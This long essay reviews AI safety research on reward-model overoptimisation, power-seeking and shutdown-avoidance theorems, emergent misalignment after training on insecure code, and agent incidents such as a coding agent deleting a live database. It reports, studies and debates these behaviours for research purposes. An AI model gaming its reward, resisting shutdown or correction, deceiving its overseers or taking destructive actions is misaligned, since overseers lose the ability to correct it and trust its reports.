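Superposition means storing more features than there are units to hold them. Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction and replaces negative readings with zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, which become the correct values $1$, $0$ and $0$. If the first two are present together, the readings are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-1$, so the network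 underestimates both. This method works well as long as features seldom occur together.

This explains why a single unit in a real network often responds to several unrelated things. It also suggested the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the overlapping signals as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero at any one time. According to the reviewer, at least one leading AI company uses versions of it in production.

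The mathematics of superposition is much easier than that of infinitely wide networks, and by the reviewer's measure it has achieved more. But it is another small mathematical model that people checked against trained networks, the kind of work Simon and colleagues are asking for. The comparison favours simple theory over elaborate theory, and Simon and colleagues likewise advise newcomers that simplicity and insight matter more than technical difficulty.

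They also describe what each field could do for the other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction inside the network, that only a few features are active at once, and that each mechanism sits in some identifiable part of the model. Learning mechanics could show when training produces such networks and explain how mechanisms form, as evolution explains anatomy. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific findings to explain. For example, researchers found that small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do, represent the numbers as waves, and theorists have since studied why training produces this representation. So far, theorists have mostly worked on what interpretability researchers had already found. A theory that predicted where to look in a large model would be a better answer to the reviewer.

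### A theory of data

A commenter on the review drew a different lesson from the theory's lack of practical success. They suggested that if such sophisticated theory explains so little about leading language models, theorists may be studying the wrong thing, and most of what needs explaining may be in the data.

There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Averaged over every possible task, no learning method does better than any other, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Any method that works must therefore rely on some structure in the tasks that people actually give it. The random-label experiment makes the same point, since only the labels differed between its runs. Evidence from trained networks points the same way. Different designs often reach similar performance, and networks trained on different data or for different purposes can develop similar internal representations,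 which is what one would expect if all of them were picking up structure in the world. (How similar they look depends heavily on how one measures it.)

People know some of this structure. Word frequencies in most languages follow a power law, and images and sounds have their own regularities. But the commenter gave an example of how limited this knowledge is. Writing Ruby and writing Python are obviously more alike than either is like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out in advance, given only a way of scoring attempts at each task.

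The reviewer replied that the theorem is just as much about the learner, because a rock doesn't generalise from any amount of data. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful than the theory of learning has been. The random-label experiment also supports the reviewer's first point. Some of its networks did far better than others on new images after training on the same true labels, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

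Simon and colleagues think the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of how networks learn from it, and they count both as part of learning mechanics. The linear network shows how the two might fit together. In that case, a list of strengths contains all the information about the data that the theory needs, and the equation describes how the network learns from it. Nobody knows what such a list should contain for natural language.

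## What theory predicted about AI behaviour and what experiments found

Scaling laws and μP predict how training will go. People who worry about dangerous AI systems also want to predict behaviour, such as whether a system will exploit flaws in its goal, resist being switched off, or pick up harmful habits that nobody meant to teach it. Theorists warned about the first two long before anyone could test them on a capable system, though their warnings varied widely in precision. Experimenters found an example of the third while studying something else.

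### Optimising a stand-in for the goal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, teachers judged by test scores may teach to the test at the expense of the subject.

The law matters for AI because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want. To train a chatbot, they ask people which of two responses is better and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and with enough optimisation the chatbot will produce responses that score higher than they should.

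Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much or how much developers stand to lose. Measuring this would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Because they could calculate the gold reward for any response, they could track it while they optimised the proxy.

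Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is used. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to make high-scoring responses more likely. For both methods, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the system had moved from the starting model. This is the average, over the new system's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become.

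For best-of-$n$ it can be worked out exactly. Rank all the responses the model might write by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ falls at point $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

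Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward from best-of-$n$ closely follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into the gain. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The true reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, where it is 1.25, and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. The peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among 60,000 would bring the true reward down to about 1.16, even though the winning response would look better than ever to the proxy.

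Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on their data, so a good fit alone would have been weak evidence for it. But they chose it when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it by running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let them predict the peak for proxies of different sizes. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so the divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

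Some of the results went against intuition. One might expect a larger language model to be better at exploiting the proxy, but models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same divergence. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, in the hope of preventing over-optimisation. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early: at any given divergence, the true reward was no higher with it than without. (Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.)

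The experiment also ruled out the simplest mathematical version of Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. A response with proxy score $s$ then has an expected true reward of

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the true reward and the noise in the proxy have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the true reward still rises whenever the proxy score does. This is the most natural model of Goodhart's law, and someone using it could have concluded that over-optimisation wastes effort but does no harm. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the true reward fall. Either the noise is distributed differently from what the model assumes, or the proxy fails in some other way,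 perhaps by judging ordinary responses well and unusual ones badly.

### Newer measurements of over-optimisation

Some later training methods adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model as a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve from the earlier work fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

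Gao and colleagues had found no equally neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model and then tested it. They assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the starting model chooses responses without knowing their rewards. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

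$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines two limits. A system that moves only a distance $K$ from a starting model that is blind to reward can raise its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, while the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average. Once the data run out, moving further from the starting model gains nothing.

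In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that adding data raises the ceiling slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

The earlier measurements showed the true reward growing like the square root of the divergence. The theorem explains why, and it also gave a new prediction about data that experiments supported. But it doesn't explain why the true reward later falls. For the proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct in their proof, the true reward never drops below a fixed fraction of the ceiling, however hard anyone optimises. Whether a real proxy does worse depends on how it errs on unusual responses, which the theorem doesn't cover. All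 of these studies also use an AI model in place of people, whose preferences may be messier, so they measure how well one model stands in for another.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AI systems would seek power whatever their final goals were, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that this attributed human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the dispute mathematically.

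They studied agents in a Markov decision process, a world with a finite number of states in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy always chooses actions that lead to the most reward in the long run.

Alexander Turner explains the idea with a small example on his website, TurnTrout. An agent can take some candy, which ends the game, or wait and then choose a chocolate bar or a hug, either of which also ends the game. The agent stays in its final state forever, so if it cares enough about the future, only the reward for that state matters. If the rewards are random, each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. An agent that cares only about the next step would be just as likely to take the candy as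 to wait.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the reward an optimal agent could get from it, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of $k$ endings has an average reward of $k/(k+1)$. The candy state, with one ending, therefore has power $1/2$, and the waiting state, with two, has power $2/3$. Waiting counts as power-seeking by this definition, and it is also optimal for most goals.

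The general theorem applies even when the rewards aren't random. Suppose candy is worth 3, chocolate 2 and a hug 1. There are six ways to rearrange these numbers among the endings. Two put the 3 on candy, and four put it on an ending the agent can reach only by waiting. The theorem covers any two sets of long-run outcomes, provided the larger contains a copy of the smaller and a few technical conditions hold. For every reward function, at least as many rearrangements then favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

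Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while an agent that stays on can reach many others. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost ends in one "game over" state, but a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of outcomes. So agents that act optimally for long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that because most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction".

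The theorem is correct, but it only applies when the world is finite, the agent can see all of it, and the outcomes have the right symmetry. "Most" means most rearrangements of a reward function's values, each counted equally, but developers don't choose reward functions by rearranging values at random. Even optimal agents don't always tend to seek power, and the paper gives an environment in which doing so is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings, but expected their main conclusions to carry over.

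### Why the lead author changed his mind

Turner's later objection is about what reward does in training. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he argues that in modern reinforcement learning, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A simplified version of the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

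Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $A$ measures how much better the result was than expected. If $A$ is positive, the step makes that action more likely, and a larger $A$ makes the step larger, much as a larger learning rate $\eta$ would. Nothing in the formula gives the network a representation of reward or a wish to obtain it.

The difference matters for the theorem because an optimal policy takes account of every action, including ones that nobody has tried. If preventing shutdown would earn a great deal of reward but the system never does it in training, that reward never enters an update. The trained system might still learn to avoid shutdown, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. A footnote in a later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, says the assumption that reward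 functions describe a trained agent's goals is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others.

Turner also rejects the step from "most goals favour this" to "training will probably produce this". Drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, he points out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of all the functions that fit a set of addition problems perfectly, almost none gets even half of the remaining problems right, yet trained networks do learn to add. Counting settings of the weights instead of functions leads to the opposite conclusion about generalisation, as Madhow and Wang's theorem shows, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent count for goals.

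In the essay, Turner calls his two papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems. He has put a warning at the top of his explanation of the first paper. The second, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that agents be optimal, but that change did not satisfy him. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a philosophical critique, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs.

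Turner's argument shows that a system trained with reward need not pursue reward, but doesn't rule out that it will. He grants that human brains learn partly from reward and that people often come to care about something close to it. His essay also sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents. When a reader asked about very long training on rewards for real-world outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, since training for agency might well produce agency. The theorem may still be informative about a system that has goals and plans well, but researchers would first have to show that training produces such a system and find out which goals it has.

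Argument rather than experiment exposed the gap. Another researcher had told Turner years earlier that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, and that a network starting from random weights might never learn to think in terms of goals. Turner disagreed, and later wrote that he had been very wrong. An experiment on the candy game wouldn't have helped much, because an ordinary learning algorithm can find the optimal policy in such a tiny world, and two thirds of the trained agents would wait, as the theory predicted. The useful experiments are on systems too complicated for training to find the optimal policy.

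### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code also made it behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code, a result that no theorem had addressed. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answered a user's request with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. But it also started to say that AI should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give dangerous advice. When a user complained of boredom, for example, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs.

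They called this emergent misalignment. According to Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the journal version of the work, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code. The original GPT-4o never did. With the more recent GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. (GPT-4o also served as the judge of which answers were harmful, and the questions were chosen to bring out the behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use.)

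The control experiments are the most informative. Models that Betley and colleagues trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied more but did not volunteer harm on unrelated subjects, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Identical code had different effects depending on the request, so the code alone can't be responsible. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to reveal.

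Training on data other than code can have the same effect. The researchers also trained models to continue lists of numbers, using lists written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. They left those instructions out of the training data, which contained only numbers, many with bad associations, such as 666. These models also gave misaligned answers, though mainly when the question's format resembled that of the training examples. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. Other researchers got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

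Researchers seem not to have expected these findings, which Betley and colleagues write surprised even specialists. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result, but this is a blog's second-hand account and deserves less weight. Theorists had long discussed systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, but these models didn't appear to pursue any goal, and they behaved badly across unrelated subjects.

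### Explanations of emergent misalignment

The suggestion about intention makes sense if a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to slip a flaw into the code without comment. Ten such examples multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and make them about even. If the user asked for flawed code, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so the examples don't change the odds, which matches the results of the controls. But after 6,000 examples the odds of malice should be overwhelming, and GPT-4o still gave acceptable or incoherent answers most of the time. Its behaviour also depended on whether the question looked like Python, which it shouldn't if the assistant's character had changed completely.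 The calculation therefore describes, at best, a tendency in training.

Studies of the networks' internals provide better evidence. One group used sparse autoencoders and found a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthened. The feature then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other groups found directions in the network's internal signals that they could add to make a model more misaligned or remove to make it less so. These interventions are stronger evidence than correlations because they change the behaviour. They suggest that many kinds of bad behaviour share some internal mechanisms, so that training one strengthens the rest.

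That still doesn't explain why training fails to find a narrow solution, in which the model writes bad code and is otherwise unchanged. Intelligibberish describes research in which separate training runs arrived at the same representation of general misalignment. The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood disturbances better. If that is right, becoming generally bad is an easier way to fit the data. Learning mechanics should then be able to explain this, though nobody has yet derived it from the mathematics.

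*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival account. Its subtitle attributes the effect to narrow training eroding a model's safety alignment. On this view, safety training had covered up misbehaviour that was already there. Erosion may contribute, but it can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had never had safety training. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. They advise caution about the exact rates. The base model answered everything with code, so they had to set each question inside a programming task, where insecure code and misaligned content are hard to tell apart. Simple erosion also doesn't easily explain why the insecure-code models kept refusing harmful requests.

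The explanations have had some practical use. Suppressing the misalignment direction during training can substantially reduce the effect, and so can a little further training on harmless examples, even from another subject. Stopping training early looks less promising, because in a chat version of the Qwen model, misalignment began to separate from the control after about 40 steps and kept growing as the model got better at the narrow task. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a new set of training data whether it will cause broad misalignment, or how much.

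| Case | What theory offered in advance | What experiments added | Strengths of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a proxy | A warning with no numbers | A curve with a peak, tested on sixty times as many responses | Theory identified the danger and later explained the square-root growth. Experiment found the fall and ruled out the simplest noise model. |
| Keeping options open | An exact theorem about optimal agents | Nothing in the original work, which consists of proofs | Theory made its assumptions explicit enough for argument to find the weak one. Only experiment can show which goals training produces. |
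| Emergent misalignment | No established prediction | The discovery, its rate in several models, and controls that narrowed down the cause | Experiment found something nobody was looking for. Theory has yet to say which training data will cause it. |

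## Whether results on present systems hold for more capable ones

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several more capable models. Today's systems will soon be outdated too. People who prioritize experiments need some findings about current systems to hold for systems that could do serious harm. Many of those who prioritize theory expect the most important findings to stop holding, perhaps suddenly.

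### Why skills might outrun goals

Soares expects that some developer will eventually train a system that generalises far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising them. Humans similarly reached the Moon even though evolution had never selected anyone for rocket engineering. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when the system's abilities generalise this way but its alignment doesn't.

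Training on many tasks teaches a system the same general lessons about how to think accurately and plan well. These lessons fit together like the rules of arithmetic. Someone who has learned to add apples can add anything, and mistakes in addition keep causing trouble. So a system that has learned part of good reasoning will tend to acquire the rest. Soares sees nothing that would correct a system's goals in the same way, since a system can reason well about how to achieve a slightly wrong goal.

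His evidence is again human evolution, the only case we have of general intelligence developing. Clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone wants to stop enjoying food and eat only as much as reproduction requires, even though we now know why hunger evolved.

Soares imagines a company that trains a system in video games and simulations to let certain characters remove it from a game, avoid stripping the landscape bare, and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities grow rapidly. Its training against wishful thinking still holds, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But staying switched on also helps with any goal, as Omohundro argued, so its training to accept shutdown fails.

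This story is coherent but relies heavily on one example. Soares admits that human developers, who can foresee the problem and adjust the training, have a better chance than natural selection did. He also summarises the central claim more than he argues for it. Millidge thinks human values might be a natural attractor too, meaning that many kinds of training would lead towards them. Soares denies this, and neither has shown which view is right for trained networks.

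The argument is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects weaker systems to keep improving on measures of alignment, so he considers good answers to moral questions only weak evidence against his view. He anticipates the complaint that this makes his view unfalsifiable, and concedes that people have already seen most of the advance warning he expects. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could a system that passed certain levels of ability without the turn, but he can't say beforehand which levels.

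### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden jump in ability. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if people can get alignment right by trial and error, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where they can't. A sudden jump and deceptive alignment are two such cases, but he considers some more mundane failures more robust.

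Wentworth thinks training on human feedback removes the problems people notice and favours the ones they overlook, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. Similarly, if a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they can earn the money by making the program fail silently. In one experiment, a network that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded.

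People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works as advertised, and nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, but the harm took decades of widespread use to appear, so a short laboratory test could not have revealed it.

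Some goals are hard to measure. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because his vote is observable, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Wentworth took this example from Christiano, and a commenter pointed out that Christiano considers the problem far less severe than Wentworth does.

The same commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it can partly work. The commenter argued that training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and that the fixes might be enough. Wentworth replied that companies will do this work anyway, because customers complain about faulty products, so alignment researchers add nothing by joining in. He also put the probability that trial and error fails for highly capable systems close to 1.

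His reply is somewhat persuasive for faults that customers notice. But safety researchers also look for faults that customers don't notice or can't explain, and researchers found emergent misalignment through an experiment, not through complaints. The commenter is right about the degree of confidence, since a handful of analogies can't justify near-certainty. But the analogies do show that an absence of visible failures is weak evidence of safety when training selects for failures that people can't see.

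### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano answered this kind of pessimism in 2026, in the discussion of *PSA*. He estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, mostly on existing systems, and expected many of their techniques and lessons to remain important as systems improve. His examples were methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check, research on how training generalises, mechanistic interpretability, and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. He thought it very plausible that better measurement and scientific understanding would be most of what matters. He said he might suggest that someone who wanted to work on alignment create examples of misalignment to study.

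He doesn't claim that everything will carry over. He sees a real chance that incremental methods will break down if AI progress becomes very fast, or that they will never work particularly well, so he also favours investment in foundations. This is an experienced researcher's judgement, and he does not support it with a result that has already held through a large increase in ability.

Another participant suggested that results may not carry over, because researchers who want to align current models will tend to find methods that depend on those models being weak, which are the easiest to find. Someone else asked how capable the systems are that a method must work for. A method that works for a system of any ability is much harder to find than one that works for the first superhuman systems, which might then help to align their successors. Results from present models are much more likely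 to hold for those first systems than for systems of any ability.

Millidge replied to Wentworth in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022). He doubts that trial and error is guaranteed to succeed even where it is possible, but he wants people to create the conditions for it to succeed. One way is his proposal, described earlier, to induce failures in harmless models. If researchers train a weak model to deceive, they know it is deceptive and can check whether their methods detect it. This avoids part of Wentworth's problem because the failure is no longer hidden from them, but it doesn't show whether a stronger model would become deceptive by itself.

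Someone can believe that the first truly dangerous system has to be safe at the first attempt without believing that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand, as Fermi's reactor suggests. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether careful iteration could take a moderately powerful system that accepts correction in situations like those in its training and make it accept correction in all situations. The essay still calls it reckless to try to build a superintelligence this way.

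*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that results might stop carrying over once systems are more intelligent than their overseers. Part of alignment is oversight, which should not be very hard when the system is less intelligent than its overseers, so success with such systems is weak evidence about smarter ones. This matters because recent success has made some people more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

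However, a system doesn't overtake its overseers at every task at once. It may already be better than they are at some, so researchers can study the change before it is complete. The experiments Cotra described deliberately create this situation by using non-experts as supervisors.

### Emergent misalignment in models of different sizes

Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a finding carries over, because many groups have tried to reproduce it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds and used a copy trained on secure code as the control. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to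 10.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B. Three more showed it with only one seed. The insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points worse than its control with one seed and 4.4 points worse with the other. For Qwen3-235B, the gaps were 1.0 and 1.2 points. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation. The correlation is suggestive, but two of the 13 are versions of the same 671-billion-parameter model, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

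If the pattern is real, testing only small models could miss harmful effects that appear in larger ones. A laboratory that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on insecure code, for example, could have concluded that the data were harmless.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found a different pattern. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which covered subjects such as incorrect financial advice as well as insecure code. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r_{\text{before}}$ originally and $r_{\text{after}}$ after training, its shift was

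$$\frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that went from 10% to 55% would have a shift of 0.5, because it moved halfway from its starting rate to the worst possible rate. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.583 |
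| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.446 |

Model size made no clear difference. The two Gemma 3 models performed almost equally, although one is three times as large as the other. Ministral had the worst result, which may be partly due to damage to its abilities, since it also lost almost 7 percentage points on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

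These results may be consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's. Every model in the table is well below the size at which they found a consistent effect from insecure code, and most of the 13 datasets contained other material. Together, the two studies suggest that small models can become broadly misaligned, but that which data cause this may depend on the model.

The two newest models shifted least, though Gemma 4 still shifted a good deal on deception. Developers may have learned to prevent the effect, but the result for Qwen3.8 may instead be an artefact of the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, these weights reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the same training may have changed this model less. Whenever a new generation of models has a new design, researchers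 have to check whether a finding has disappeared or their method has stopped working.

Results on remedies also vary. Betley and colleagues found little promise in stopping training early, at least for one Qwen model, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that it often worked. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early could avoid it and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned.

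### From one generation to the next

Other safety results also change between generations, sometimes for the worse. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open models and found the third the most vulnerable to harmful requests and the fourth the least, though the study was too small to establish statistical significance. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared releases from four model families and found that safety got worse in the GPT and Claude families and better in the Pixtral and Qwen families, although Claude models remained the safest overall. Extrapolating from one earlier model would not have predicted these results.

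Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline from news and company reports of AI agents causing harm, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database. Almost every one had a control that lacked only the supposed cause. For the database incident, the control was the same task, except that the agent's tests used a temporary database. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

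Some of the mistakes had disappeared. In 51 of the 108 reconstructions, the five models never repeated the harm, but older or weaker models did in 23 of those 51 with the same set-up. Wang and colleagues then tried a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the 63 reconstructions they could run with it. It caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. This looks like progress, but the gap between the new model and the best earlier one is within the margin of error.

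In this study, differences between the reconstructed situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained 2%. A situation that was dangerous for one model was usually dangerous for the others, which is some of the best evidence that results on present systems will hold for more capable ones. But the five models are close in ability, so their similarity is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

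OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though most of the other safety measures improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but there could also be fewer flags because its misbehaviour is harder to spot. Wentworth's argument is about this ambiguity.

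Soares's claim requires evidence that alignment fails where ability does not. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that models stay almost as useful when their inputs change in form but not meaning, while their alignment largely fails to carry over. This resembles the pattern Soares describes, but each model's ability is fixed, so the result doesn't show that growing ability would produce the same pattern.

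### Theorems depend on their assumptions

A theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions, however capable the system is, which is one reason people want theory first. But researchers still have to find out whether a more capable system meets those assumptions. The assumptions behind μP hold only briefly in training, trained systems need not have the goals that Turner's theorem assumes, and ARC's theorem covers only untrained networks.

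The biologist Richard Levins argued that a model can have at most two of generality, precision and realism. Logical induction is general and precise but far from realistic. Soares's argument is general, and he hopes it is realistic, but it doesn't specify a date, level of ability or rate of failure. It also assumes that a capable system's goals are separate from its skills, so that one can change while the other stays the same. If training mixes the two, the argument needs revising.

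Theory still has an advantage here, because researchers can check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for the next system, whereas a measurement alone doesn't show when it will stop applying. Suppose models have misbehaved in 1% of tests at every level of ability so far. One hypothesis is that the rate will stay at 1%, and another is that it will jump to 50% once models can tell tests from real use. Both fit the data equally well, and more tests at the same levels won't separate them. To choose between them, researchers need an explanation of why the rate is 1%, or a model that can tell tests from real use.

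### Predictions for the next generation

Researchers could test these views by publishing predictions about the next generation of models before its release, based on measurements of the present one. Suppose there are 20 safety measures, and for each one the researchers state a range in which the new model should fall if present findings carry over. People who expect continuity give each prediction a 90% chance of success, and people who expect change give it 60%. If 18 of the 20 succeed, the result is

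$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{18} \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.4}\right)^{2} \approx 92$$

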